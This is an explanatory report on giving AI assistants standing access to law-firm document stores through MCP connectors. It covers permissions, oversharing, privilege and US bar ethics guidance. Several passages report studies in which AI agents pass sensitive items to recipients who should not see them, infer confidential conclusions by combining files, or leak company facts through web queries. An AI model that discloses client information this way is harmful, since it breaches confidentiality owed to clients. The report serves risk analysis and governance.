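# Giving AI Systems Standing Access to Confidential Document Stores: Permissions, Information Barriers, Audit Trails and Privilege

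## How AI systems read an organisation's documents

Law firms, company legal departments, banks, accountants and consultants keep their working papers in document stores, which hold an organisation's files and the rules about who may open them. iManage and NetDocuments are the best known in law firms, while SharePoint and Box serve organisations of all kinds. When AI tools such as ChatGPT first reached these offices, staff pasted in passages or uploaded files they had picked out themselves. Since the spring of 2026, the main legal document stores have made it easy to buy standing access, in which an organisation gives an AI system a credential that lets it read the store repeatedly without a person choosing each document.

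The AI system may be an assistant, which answers a person's questions, or an agent, which also uses software tools to carry out a series of steps. In both cases, software now selects text that a lawyer used to select by hand, and that text goes to more places than most users expect.

### Inside a law firm's document store

Lawyers file their work by matter. A matter is one piece of work for one client, such as negotiating a lease or defending a claim. A client may have one matter or several hundred. Each matter usually has its own workspace, with folders for correspondence, drafts, advice and signed documents. Each document has a profile (author, type, date, client, matter number) and a version history.

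Workspaces, folders and documents also have access lists, which name the accounts that may read or change them. Administrators usually list groups, such as the property team or the London partners, rather than individuals, and anyone who joins a group can open whatever the group can. What a lawyer can open therefore depends on many small decisions made by many people over many years, and few lawyers could describe it. Where clients' interests conflict, the firm adds an information barrier, a set of rules and controls that keep people working for one client out of the other's files. The store also logs which account opened which document, and when.

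All this is hard to check by eye because there are so many documents. NetDocuments reports that Akin, a US law firm, has more than 900 lawyers and over 65 million documents, or roughly 70,000 per lawyer.

### Connectors, tokens and the Model Context Protocol

A connector is software that lets an AI system search and read a document store. Without one, legal teams exported, copied and re-uploaded documents before an assistant could use them, according to *Introducing HighQ MCP*, a Thomson Reuters post promoting a connector for its own client-collaboration platform. Early connectors were each built for one AI tool and one store, so a firm with four tools and two stores might need eight.

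The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI systems to document stores. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have since adopted it, according to the analyst Cameron's *iManage unveils open protocol* (2026). MCP divides the work between a host, a server and a client. The host is the AI application that the lawyer types into. The server is a program in front of the document store that presents the store's functions as "tools", each with a name and a description that a language model can use. The client is the part of the host that connects to one server.

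Anthropic's *iManage Work* lists fourteen tools that iManage's server offers to Claude. They include tools for searching documents and workspaces, listing a folder's contents, reading a document's profile or earlier versions, fetching its text and downloading the file. Judging by their names, all fourteen are read-only. However, Anthropic warns that it does not control which tools developers offer and cannot verify that they won't change.

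The credential is usually an access token, a string of data that proves to the store that whoever holds it may act within a permission scope, the set of documents and actions the credential allows. Under delegated access, the AI system uses one person's rights. If it uses a service account instead, it has that account's own rights, which are often broader. Under the security rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026), developers must store tokens securely because a thief who obtains one can make requests that look legitimate to the store.

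### One question, from prompt to answer

Suppose that a lawyer acts for a retail chain and types into an assistant: "What notice period did we agree with the landlord?"

1. *Sign-in.* The first time, the assistant's request reaches the store without a token, and the server refuses it and points to a sign-in service. A browser window opens, the lawyer signs in and approves the connection, and the service issues an access token. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the assistant must then send that token with every web request. The service may also issue a refresh token, which the assistant can exchange for new access tokens later, so the lawyer may not see the sign-in page again for some time. Often an administrator has to act first. In Thomson Reuters' *NetDocuments connector*, a help page for the company's CoCounsel assistant, an administrator adds the connector and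 each person then authorises it individually.

2. *Prompt.* The assistant sends the question to the language model, together with a list of the tools that every connected server offers. The lawyer named neither the client nor the lease. The model has to work these out from the conversation, ask, or search broadly. It then writes a request to use the search tool, with words such as "lease", "landlord" and "notice".

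3. *Search.* The assistant passes the request to the server. The server checks that the token is valid and meant for it, and the store searches the documents that the lawyer's account can open. In a product brief iManage (2026) claims that its server uses client and matter structure to guide the AI to the right content. Even so, a broad search might return the signed lease, two drafts, a later deed that changed the notice clause, and a lease that the firm negotiated with the same landlord for a different client.

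4. *Retrieval.* In this step the AI system finds passages in the store and places them in the model's input. The model picks from the results and asks for the text. The server returns it, the assistant adds it to the conversation, and the whole conversation goes back to the model. This may happen several times.

5. *Answer.* The model writes that the tenant must give six months' notice and cites the clause. If it fetched the lease and missed the later deed, the answer will be fluent and wrong.

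The lawyer may never have opened, or even seen, any of the files. Some assistants ask for approval before they use a tool. Thomson Reuters recommends an "Ask First" setting for sensitive tools in its HighQ setup guide until users are comfortable with the connection.

By the end, text from the store may sit in all of these places:

| Place | What lands there | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's conversation history | The question, search results, fetched text and answer | Usually the AI vendor, under its contract with the firm |
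| The servers that run the model | The same text again, each time the model runs | The model's developer or a cloud company, which may not be the AI vendor |
| Caches | Fetched text, for a limited time | The AI application |
| Downloaded files | Whole documents | The AI application or the lawyer's computer |
| The assistant's logs | Prompts and tool requests, sometimes with results | The AI vendor or the firm |
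| The store's logs | Account, document, time and perhaps the search words | The firm or the store's vendor |
| Wherever the answer goes next | An email, a note or a draft, perhaps in another matter's folder | The firm and anyone who receives it |

A synced connector copies every document it covers into a separate index ahead of time, while a live connector avoids that extra copy by querying the store at the time of each request.

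Vendors' descriptions are hard to reconcile with this list. In its March 2026 release, NetDocuments promised MCP connections "with no content leaving the platform". But according to the company's Q&A, *AI & MCP Integrations*, the server sends the relevant content to the AI tool as text, limited to what the signed-in user may see. Both statements can be true only if "content" in the release means the stored file, and a client who wants to know who has received the terms of a lease cares about the text.

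iManage has published two versions of one announcement. In the newswire text, iManage (2026) claims that its server removes the need for the AI tool to store a copy. On its own website iManage (2026) leaves that claim out and advises customers to ask their AI vendors what data leaves iManage and how they handle it. Cameron's analysis repeats the no-copy claim as a feature of the product. The website's advice is the sounder guide, because MCP covers only the exchange. In its overview the Model Context Protocol project leaves each AI application to decide how to manage the text it receives, so a promise that nothing stays behind has to come from the AI vendor's contract and settings.

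### What MCP standardises and what it leaves open

MCP specifies the format of messages and how an assistant discovers and uses a server's tools. Where a server requires sign-in, it also specifies how the assistant obtains and presents a token. The current version, dated 28 July 2026, drops the opening handshake, so each request stands alone (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It also puts the tool's name in the header of each web request, so a firm's network gateway can allow or block the request without opening the message.

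On the store's side of the connection, authorization is optional in MCP, so a server can comply with the standard without requiring a token. The standard also doesn't specify which documents an account should be able to open, how finely permission scopes divide the store, how good the search is or what the logs record. Adding a compliant connector therefore doesn't correct a firm's careless access lists. Beckstead argues in *MCP Is Standard. What You Get Through It Isn't* that MCP settles how AI tools connect but not what they receive. He works in marketing at NetDocuments, which sells the richer context he recommends, but Cameron, who sells neither product, makes much the same distinction.

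The AI application controls how long to keep the conversation, whether to ask before using a tool, and which other connectors to switch on alongside the document store. The previous version of the Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) requires an application to obtain the user's explicit consent before using any tool, but states that the protocol itself cannot enforce this.

Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another, and the full history stays with the host. This protects the lawyer's conversation from the store's vendor, but the store may then record a search for "lease notice landlord" and a request for five documents without recording the question that prompted them.

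Separate servers also do not keep their text apart once it reaches the assistant. *NetDocuments Collaborates With Anthropic On Legal Industry MCP* (Bashorun, 2026), a NetDocuments post, promotes Claude's ability to reason across the firm's repository, the web, email and other tools "all in a single request". Text from all of them then goes into one model input.

### How standing access arrived in legal work

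NetDocuments was the first of the two large legal vendors to move. In a release that Utah Business (2026) carried on 5 March, it announced that customers on its ndMAX Enterprise plan could connect ChatGPT, Claude and other MCP-compatible tools from 1 April 2026. Cameron reports that a collaboration with Anthropic followed on 12 May. *NetDocuments Connector Risk*, a listing by the security vendor PromptArmor, describes the Claude connector as read-only.

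iManage launched its MCP server on 14 May and named Harvey and Legora (two AI products for lawyers), ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot as systems that could use it. The launch brought standing access within reach of most of the largest firms: according to company figures in Solicitors Journal's *iManage reports significant global growth*, 83% of the top 100 global firms use iManage.

A company named in a launch announcement may not yet have a working connection, however. On 20 August, Ashraf (2026) wrote in *Making legal AI work with the systems firms already trust* that Thomson Reuters still only planned to connect CoCounsel to iManage's MCP server. iManage announced a plug-in for ChatGPT Enterprise on 17 September, according to Blake (2026) in *iManage Links Its Document Vault to ChatGPT Enterprise*. On 16 October, Legora and iManage (2026) announced plans for their own MCP connection,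 five months after iManage put Legora on its list.

In *NetDocuments Expands Its MCP Ecosystem*, Crnkovich and Harris list Claude, Copilot, Perplexity, Google's Gemini Enterprise, Harvey and Legora as able to connect to NetDocuments by late summer. They quote a customer, the IT director of the law firm Stark & Stark, on what changed: "No uploading documents. No selecting files." Litigation stores now offer similar connections. According to Relativity's *Anthropic Claude* (2026), users of RelativityOne, a platform for reviewing evidence, connect it to Claude by picking Relativity from a list in Claude's settings and pasting in a server address.

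Standing access existed before these launches. Legora's users could already browse and search iManage documents, and save documents back, through a custom integration. MCP made it easier to add more AI tools. It also allows those tools to do more than read. The connection that Legora and iManage plan would let lawyers move documents and update their details from inside Legora.

### Confidentiality, privilege and access control

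Vendors use words such as "governed" and "secure" loosely enough to blur three separate ideas.

Confidentiality is a professional duty that binds people. A lawyer must keep a client's information secret unless the client consents or an exception applies. The duty is very broad, and in the retail chain's case it covers the lease, the emails and even the fact that the client is thinking of closing the shop.

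Privilege is a rule of evidence and is much narrower than confidentiality. It lets a client refuse to hand over confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice when an opponent or a court demands them. A signed lease is not privileged, because the landlord also has it, but a lawyer's memo on how the tenant could get out of the lease normally is. The client can lose that protection through waiver, usually by disclosing the memo, so it matters who else receives its text.

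Access control is a technical matter of whether a given account can open a given document. If someone files the memo in a folder that the whole firm can read, a trainee in the tax team can open it, and so can an AI assistant that uses the trainee's rights. The firm still owes the client the same duty, and the trainee still has no legitimate reason to read the memo.

A vendor's promise that its connector respects existing permissions covers only access control. A client may never have agreed to let an AI vendor receive a memo, and a court will apply its own test for privilege regardless of what the access list allowed.

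## How disclosure risk differs from pasting text by hand

Client text reaches an AI vendor whether a lawyer pastes it in or a connector fetches it, so most of the difference in risk comes from whether a person or a model selects the text.

| Factor | Manual input | Standing access |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the text | A person, who has usually opened the file | The model, which writes search requests and picks from the results |
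| How much the AI system can reach | What the person pastes or uploads | Every document that the credential opens, including ones the user has never heard of |
| How long access lasts | One conversation, though the vendor may keep the text longer | Until the credential expires or someone revokes it |
| Who can notice a mistake | The person, before sending | The reader of the answer, afterwards, and only if the answer shows it |
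| Whether facts from separate files come together | Only if the person pastes the files together | Routinely, because passages from many files enter one model input |
| What record remains | A chat history in whichever account the person used; the store may show only that someone opened the file | The store's log of searches and fetches, plus the AI application's own history |

### Selection and the chance to catch a mistake

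Letting a person choose which text to paste is a weak safeguard against disclosure. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) describes a case, reported in the news early that year, in which a US government official accidentally released internal documents of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency through a public AI service. The documents were not classified, but the agency had never meant them for public AI systems. The official was highly trained and doing routine work, and no attacker was involved. The disclosure was still limited to the documents the official had picked.

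With standing access, the model chooses which documents to use and then has to leave out of its answer anything the recipient shouldn't see. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this in 125 simulated office tasks, in which an agent searches a user's email, chats and meeting notes, then writes to a manager, a colleague or an outside partner. Each task normally mixed four items the recipient needed with four the recipient should not see.

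Depending on which of nine models it used, the agent passed on at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, partly because it shared less overall, conveying only 53% of the items the recipient needed. The data were synthetic, every task contained something to leak, and GPT-5, the newest model tested, is now more than a year old. However, Fu and colleagues found that neither size nor longer reasoning solved the problem, and that larger models sometimes leaked more, so waiting for bigger models may not help much.

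The user is badly placed to catch improper disclosures that the model misses. A lawyer about to paste the wrong client's lease can see the client's name at the top. If a connector fetches the lease instead, the lawyer sees only an answer and perhaps some citations. If one sentence of that answer comes from a memo the lawyer should never have read, nothing flags it, because the store allowed access, and the colleague who would have recognised the memo isn't part of the conversation.

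A credential also covers documents the firm files later, so an AI system can read a memo as soon as someone saves it to the wrong folder. According to the *State of Data Security Report* (2025) from Varonis, which sells data security software, apps unused for weeks or months still have permission to read sensitive data. A lawyer who tried an AI tool and disliked it may have forgotten a connection that still works.

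### How search turns old oversharing into disclosure

Oversharing means that documents are open to more people than need them. In Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness*, the typical cases are sites shared with the whole organisation and confidential documents that large distribution groups can open. In law firms, it arises from ordinary work, as when a partner opens a folder to the whole office to meet a deadline and never closes it, or a lawyer moves from property to tax and keeps both teams' access rights. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* points out that no single lapse of this kind seemed serious when people had to search deliberately to find the file.

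Before AI systems had standing access, a wrongly shared file usually stayed private because someone had to suspect it existed, guess where it was or what words it contained, and then open it. Document stores have long had full-text search, so a determined trainee could already search for "redundancy", but few did, and those who did knew they were prying.

An AI system can disclose a confidential document without anyone looking for it. When a trainee asks about notice periods, the system searches everything the trainee's account can open, and its answer may draw on a redundancy plan that nobody knew to look for. The trainee already had permission to open the plan before the firm switched on the connector. Until the firm corrects its permissions, any question can bring up material it left open by mistake.

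*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a test case in which a user asks an agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a colleague. The folder holds three files with harmless titles, but one is a headcount plan with pay guidance that the human resources team had put there temporarily. The agent shares all three. Neither the folder nor the file's title indicates that the plan is restricted, so the model cannot tell that it is.

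### Five documents against 8,000

A lawyer who pastes five documents into an assistant exposes at most those five, and has chosen each of them. If the assistant instead has standing access to 400,000 documents through the lawyer's account, and the firm has wrongly shared 2% of them, the assistant can fetch any of 8,000 documents that the lawyer should not be able to read.

These numbers describe reach, and most of the 8,000 may never appear in an answer. (Reach in the wider sense is 400,000, since the AI vendor could receive text from any of them.) To estimate what one answer discloses, assume that it draws on ten passages, each from a document chosen at random. Each passage then has a 2% chance of coming from a wrongly shared document, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. On the same assumptions, a lawyer who asks ten questions in a day has a 1 − 0.98^100 chance,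 or about 87%, of receiving at least one wrongly shared passage.

Real retrieval isn't random, because a search engine picks passages that resemble the question. That has two effects on the 18%.

Several passages tend to come from the same document, which makes failures rarer but larger. If all ten came from one randomly chosen document, the chance of including a wrongly shared source would drop to 2%, but if that document was wrongly shared, the entire answer would rest on it.

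Relevance can move the figure much further, in either direction. The chance depends on the proportion of wrongly shared documents among those that resemble the question, which may be far from 2%. For a question about the lawyer's own well-kept matter, the proportion might be 0.5%, which gives a chance of about 5%. For a question about pay, a disciplinary case or a landlord who appears in several clients' files, it might be 10%, which gives about 65%. The 18% figure is therefore probably too low for sensitive subjects, where a disclosure does the most harm.

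Legal files make this worse because they look so alike. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) ran a standard retrieval system over 362 non-disclosure agreements, and more than 95% of the passages it returned came from the wrong agreement. When one question asked about the agreement of a company named Evelozcity, the system returned the heading of a different company's agreement. Adding a summary of about 150 characters to each passage, to give some indication of its source, roughly halved the error rate across four sets of legal documents.

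That system was a basic one with no client or matter filters, so the 95% figure does not predict how iManage or NetDocuments would perform. The test also did not involve permissions, so a wrong agreement was only irrelevant, whereas in a firm's store it may belong to another client. Naming the client in the question is clearly not enough to keep a search within that client's files.

### How much companies actually overshare

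The 2% is an assumption, and the evidence for a better estimate is poor. Nearly all the measurements come from companies that sell software for finding and fixing oversharing, and most are file counts that don't show what fraction of the store those files make up.

The closest match is in a post for the vendor Concentric AI. *2026 Microsoft Copilot Security Concerns Explained* (Stone, 2025) reports that 16% of business-critical data is overshared, an average of 802,000 files per organisation. Using 16% in the formula above gives a chance per answer of about 83%. But the 16% figure describes the business-critical data of Concentric AI's customers, and a law firm that files by matter may well overshare less.

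Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report* (2025), which uses live data from its customers in six industries between January and June 2025, found that 57% of the records organisations had shared with all their staff contained sensitive information. This is not the share of sensitive records that were open to all staff. The company gives no sample size. It also left out values below 1,000, assuming that customers had already dealt with those risks. Excluding these values raises the averages.

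Concentric AI reports that Microsoft Copilot accessed almost three million sensitive records per customer in the half-year. It also counted just over 3,000 user interactions with Copilot per customer, or nearly 1,000 sensitive records per interaction. An ordinary answer doesn't draw on that many records, so "accessed" must mean something broader than reading a passage to produce an answer, but Concentric AI doesn't define the term.

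Varonis had a larger sample of 1,000 organisations and nearly 10 billion files and other cloud resources. In 90% of the organisations, Copilot could bring up sensitive files for every employee, and the average organisation had more than 25,000 sensitive folders open to all staff. The folder figure is more informative, because an organisation with one such file counts towards the 90% as much as an organisation with a million. Varonis doesn't explain how it chose the organisations, and the report ends with an offer of a free risk assessment.

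Cyera's *Announcing the Copilot Risk Report* (2026), which also promotes a free scan, reports that more than 23,000 sensitive files are typically open to every employee. It cites hundreds of assessments of Microsoft 365 but doesn't describe its method. Cyera counts files and Varonis counts folders, so their similar totals don't corroborate each other.

None of these vendors gives separate figures for law firms, but their figures do support the weaker claim that sensitive files open to everyone are common in large companies.

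Surveys give more direct evidence of harm. ShareGate, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, surveyed more than 850 IT and security leaders in the US, Canada and Europe. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *ShareGate survey says AI exposed data at 29% of firms* that 29% of organisations had experienced an AI-driven data exposure. Although 93% of respondents were confident in their governance, only 51% had completed a full review after switching on the AI tools. Microsoft, which also sells security controls, reports in its 2026 Data Security Index that 32% of data security incidents at surveyed organisations involved AI tools. Microsoft's figure doesn't separate pasting from standing access.

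### Facts combined across files

An assistant with access to a document store can reveal a secret even if every permission is set correctly. Intelligence analysts have long worried about the mosaic effect, in which small pieces of information disclose more together than each does alone. Suppose a trainee asks an assistant what the firm is doing for a listed company. Three documents are open to everyone at the firm: a room booking for "Project Heron", a conflicts email that names the company and a rival, and a draft timetable with an announcement date. None of them mentions a takeover, but the assistant may infer one from the three documents and mention it in its answer.

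*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines this risk by three conditions: the conclusion is sensitive, no single result supports it, and some set of two or more results does. Access control misses this risk because it checks passages one at a time. If an answer draws on ten passages, the store makes ten permission decisions but none about the 1,013 possible combinations of two or more (2^10 − 10 − 1).

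The team measured the effect with 1,000 synthetic tasks that an agent could complete only by using results from two to five sources. In their example, an assistant prepares an expense report for an employee's manager. It has a restaurant charge, a matching calendar entry, a contact card showing that the lunch guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about non-compete clauses. The assistant writes in the report that the employee may be looking for another job.

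In a benchmark of six models, the models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%, without being attacked. The tasks were designed so that the conclusion followed from material the agent needed anyway, and Qiao and colleagues state that the benchmark doesn't estimate how often this happens in real use. The models averaged 20.4 on a 100-point score that rewards finishing the task without disclosure, and three instructions to be careful added only about 3.4 points on average.

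An agent can also combine documents over the course of a conversation. In the second test case from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, a user has the agent read an overview that outside partners may see, then a confidential quarterly report, and then asks for a combined summary to send to a partner. Both reads are proper, but the summary would give the partner confidential information. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research on agents, calls this composition and concludes that controls on individual steps address it less than they address any other kind of leak. Removing confidential documents from the results only partly solves the problem because, as *ACCESS DENIED INC* (2025) argues, models can reconstruct restricted facts from the surrounding context.

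If the assistant can also search the web, its queries may carry pieces of confidential information out of the firm. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) tested agents built on six open-source models that research a question using both company files and the web. The agents frequently leaked company information in their web queries, and someone who saw only the queries could piece it together. Training the agents only to do the task better increased the leakage. A lawyer who pastes files by hand runs the same risk if web search is on, but the assistant has fewer facts to leak.

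### What staff already paste

The comparison so far has assumed a careful lawyer who pastes five well-chosen documents into an approved tool. Many people don't work that way.

Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) tracked how hundreds of thousands of employees at 222 companies moved data during 2025. It found that 39.7% of interactions with AI tools, including prompts and copy-and-paste actions, involved sensitive data, and that the average employee entered such data once every three days. Cyberhaven sells data security software, and its customers decide what counts as sensitive. It excluded customers that mark everything as sensitive, but the percentage still partly reflects how strictly companies label their files.

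According to People Matters, LayerX, a browser security company, found that enterprise users paste into AI tools an average of 6.8 times a day, and that 3.8 of those pastes contain corporate data, a much broader category than confidential data. LayerX's widely repeated 77% figure needs more care. Underhill (2025) is headlined *77% of Employees Share Company Secrets on ChatGPT, Report Warns*, but the article also gives 77% as ChatGPT's share of online access to language models, and puts the share of employees who paste data at about 18%.

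The National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, and CybSafe, which sells software for managing staff security behaviour, polled 6,500 people in seven countries. According to ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools*, 43% said they had shared sensitive workplace information with AI tools. The three studies count interactions, pastes and people respectively, so their percentages can't be ranked, but all three suggest the habit is widespread.

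Much of this text goes to accounts that the employer doesn't control. Akamai, which now owns LayerX, reports that 47% of workplace AI conversations, and more than 60% of those with ChatGPT, run through personal identities. Cyberhaven puts personal accounts at 32.3% of ChatGPT use and 58.2% of Claude use. The two vendors monitor different customers, which may explain the almost twofold difference in their ChatGPT figures. Even at the lower figure, a firm can't see, delete or preserve a large part of what its staff paste. The legal consequences can also be severe. In February 2026, a US judge refused privilege for documents that a defendant had created on their own using a consumer chatbot.

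### The case for an approved connector

If lawyers are going to use AI regardless, an approved connector may be safer than pasting in text by hand, as they do now. Paul Walker of iManage, who has a commercial interest, argues that without a connector, people have to copy documents out of a trusted store and paste them into an outside system. He says many organisations allow this copying because they want the benefits of AI.

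The most obvious gain is that staff are more likely to be using a corporate account. Akamai found that 98% of conversations in Gemini Enterprise and 91% in Microsoft 365 Copilot ran under corporate identities. The high figures are unsurprising because companies buy these products for their staff, but an employer with a contract and administrator controls is better placed than one whose associate has put a client's memo in a personal account.

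A live connector can also prevent bulk exports. Without a connector, a team that wants AI help across a whole matter may download several hundred files and upload them elsewhere. That creates a second copy outside the store's access lists and deletion rules, which somebody has to remember to remove. A synced connector doesn't avoid this problem, because it makes a bulk copy of its own.

A connector usually also leaves a more useful log. When a lawyer pastes a memo into a personal AI account, the document store may record only that the lawyer opened it. With a connector, the firm can usually find out which documents the AI system fetched. Microsoft claims that its Purview tools let administrators see how staff use Copilot and agents, and help them find oversharing. An article on Mondaq warns in-house lawyers that every AI session leaves something that may end up on a privilege log or in a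 document request. Even so, a firm trying to learn what went wrong is much better off with a record than without one.

All of this assumes that the connector replaces pasting, but there is little evidence that it does. Harmonic Security, another vendor, analysed 1.9 million minutes of AI sessions and found that employees use personal accounts for work 64.5% of the time (Lagonsin, 2026, *Employees use personal AI accounts for work, study finds*). Meanwhile, 45.6% of personal activity took place on plans that employers pay for. People seem to use whichever tool is open, so buying an approved one won't by itself move the work into it.

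Newer figures are consistent with this. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report Six-Month Update* (2026) reports that uploads, downloads and copy-and-paste actions involving AI services rose from 21.2 million in June 2025 to 38.1 million in June 2026. Over roughly the same period, the average number of AI services per company fell from 50.5 to 47.6. Staff may be settling on approved tools, but they are moving more text by hand. Cyberhaven gives no per-company figure for these actions, so some of the rise could come from new customers.

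According to the same update, the number of people using desktop AI applications, which can read files on a computer directly, grew by 43.2% between January and June 2026. They can read confidential documents without pasting or a connector to the document store. A lawyer who downloads a matter folder to a laptop and points one of these applications at it bypasses the store's controls.

A connector therefore reduces disclosure risk only if the firm also closes off personal accounts and keeps the connector's reach narrow. A firm that adds one and changes nothing else keeps the old risk and adds the risk from the 8,000 documents. The case for connectors is weakest for agents that run in the background. Walker of iManage asks how a firm can preserve ethical walls when no person is directly involved, and says he can't yet claim to have the answer.

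## Professional duties and client consent before connecting

A law firm that connects an AI system to its document store makes a decision for every client whose files are stored there, and most of those clients will not know. Before anyone creates a credential, the firm has to determine whether its professional duties allow the connection, which clients it must ask, and what the AI vendor has promised in writing. In the United States, these duties come from rules that each state adopts for its lawyers and that bar associations interpret. In 2026, several bar associations addressed AI agents that can access a firm's files.

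### What California, New York and Florida ask

The State Bar of California has addressed standing access most directly. In August 2025 the California Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider guidance on lawyers' use of agents. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026) submitted the resulting guidance to the State Bar's trustees on 14 May 2026 in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, and the State Bar has since published it.

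In 2023 the State Bar told lawyers to anonymise client information before entering it into an AI tool. A firm using a connector could hardly have followed that instruction, because a connector fetches files with the names included. In its 2026 guidance, the State Bar drops the instruction and ties the care a lawyer must take to how much the system can reach and how freely it can act. It warns that agents connected to email, document management systems and client files "may have persistent or automated access to large volumes of confidential client information", and says that attorneys "must carefully evaluate and limit the scope of such access".

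The State Bar is concerned that a badly configured agent could disclose confidential information, including from one matter to another, or expose privileged material. Lawyers must not let an agent send client information outside the firm on its own, without safeguards and human review. They also can't rely on a vendor's general marketing assurances. They have to take reasonable steps to understand how the product collects, stores and discloses information, with help from IT specialists if necessary, and reassess it when the vendor changes the model.

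These passages refer to agents, but they also apply to a read-only assistant. The State Bar also lists AI tools "integrated with other applications and data" as a separate risk level, and an assistant with a connector is such a tool.

The guidance interprets duties that already bind California lawyers, and the State Bar is also revising the official comments to its rules. Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) reports that a committee raised the threshold for confidentiality violations in June and scheduled another comment session for August. Legislators have moved faster. Dechert's *Scrutiny Of AI At The Bar* (2026) reports that SB 574, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bars lawyers from inputting confidential information into AI tools unless access to the inputs is restricted to the lawyer and people the lawyer authorises. The vendor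 ends up with the same text when a connector fetches it, so a firm would be rash to rely on the argument that nobody "inputs" it.

The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October, devotes Guideline 9E to agentic AI and systems authorised to act. Guideline 9D covers the supervision of nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems, 4A covers consent, and 6A and 6B cover confidentiality. Under these guidelines, a firm can't treat a connector as an ordinary IT purchase, because the lawyers' duty to supervise extends to both the vendor and the software. The guidelines advise New York lawyers but don't amend the state's rules, according to Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026), a post from a company that sells privacy software.

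Florida's text is still a proposal. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reported on 3 December that the Florida Bar's ethics review committee would vote on it the following week, with a final vote by the board of governors likely in the spring. The drafters describe a lawyer who gives an agent broad access and asks it to manage a calendar. The agent might then set other agents to review the lawyer's emails, record and transcribe meetings, notify the people invited and draft agendas. A request for help with appointments could therefore lead to software reading every client's correspondence. The drafters treat each of these tasks as a separate risk, and a lawyer who doesn't understand them can quickly break the law or the ethics rules.

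A firm with offices in all three states often has one document store for all of them. There is no national standard, although a New York City Bar Association committee called for one in August (Keckley, 2026, *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*). Unless the firm divides the store by office, the simplest option is a connection designed to meet the strictest state's rules.

### The older rules underneath

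All of this guidance rests on the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association (ABA) publishes and states adopt with changes. Under Rule 1.6(a), a lawyer may not reveal information relating to a client's representation without informed consent, unless the disclosure is "impliedly authorized in order to carry out the representation" or another exception applies. For example, a lawyer hired to negotiate a contract doesn't need to ask the client before sending the client's draft to the other side's lawyer.

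Rule 1.6(c), which the ABA added in 2012, deals with accidents and intruders. It requires reasonable efforts to prevent inadvertent or unauthorised disclosure of client information, and unauthorised access to it. A leak alone doesn't breach the rule if the lawyer's efforts were reasonable. Comment 18 to the rule gives five factors for judging them:

1. how sensitive the information is;
2. how likely disclosure is without additional safeguards;
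3. what those safeguards cost;
4. how difficult they are to put in place; and
5. how far they get in the way of representing clients.

The second factor is what one more safeguard would achieve. Suppose a firm is about to connect an assistant to its whole document store and could limit each request to the matter the lawyer is working on. The store holds highly sensitive documents, such as merger plans and medical records, and without the limit any question might bring them up. The limit is fairly cheap to add if the store is already organized by matter, and it would barely hinder a lawyer drafting a lease. On those facts, the firm would struggle to defend leaving the limit out. The balance changes for a lawyer searching old matters for a precedent, because the limit would defeat the purpose of the search.

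Rule 5.3 requires lawyers with managerial or supervisory authority to make reasonable efforts to ensure that nonlawyers who work for them act compatibly with the lawyers' own duties. The comments extend this to outside services, including companies that store client files online, and list contract terms that protect client information among the factors to weigh. The rule applies easily to an AI vendor but less well to the software itself. California's committee treats supervising such software, which it calls "technological agents", as part of a lawyer's competence. Either way, lawyers remain answerable, including junior lawyers. In California, a subordinate may not use an AI tool in a way that breaches the subordinate's own duties, even on a supervisor's instructions.

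The ABA applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued on 29 July 2024. The duties it lists, as quoted by the US law firm Akerman, include protecting client information, communicating with clients, and supervising employees and agents. Lawyers need informed consent before they put client information into a self-learning tool. These tools use what people type to improve the model, and the ABA's committee was concerned that one client's information might surface in an answer to someone else.

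That consent has to be detailed. According to a guide by the IARDC, which disciplines lawyers in Illinois, the ABA's committee expects the lawyer to tell the client why, in the lawyer's best judgment, the tool is being used, what the specific risks are, what kinds of information the lawyer will disclose, and how others might use that information against the client. The committee also warned against boilerplate consent clauses in engagement letters.

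### The dispute over consent

Lawyers disagree about whether Opinion 512 and the state guidance require consent for every AI tool that receives client information, or only for risky ones.

There is some support for asking clients for consent every time. Legal Dive reports that a 2024 New York State Bar Association report described Florida as requiring written client consent. *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance On AI Use*, a law firm's summary on Mondaq, describes California as forbidding lawyers to input confidential information into AI without informed consent. The reasoning is that the information belongs to the client, who can't make it secret again once it has reached a vendor, so the client should choose.

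However, the summary on Mondaq goes further than California's text, which applies the ban to tools that "may present material risks to confidentiality or security". A tool without such risks needs no consent under that sentence, though a lawyer must still consider telling the client about the AI. Other bodies draw similar lines. According to NY Daily Record (2024), a New York City Bar committee separated closed systems, which consist of a firm's own protected databases, from systems that share what users enter with third parties. The state guidance therefore agrees more than the commentary on it suggests. The remaining dispute is how to classify an AI vendor that works under a strict contract.

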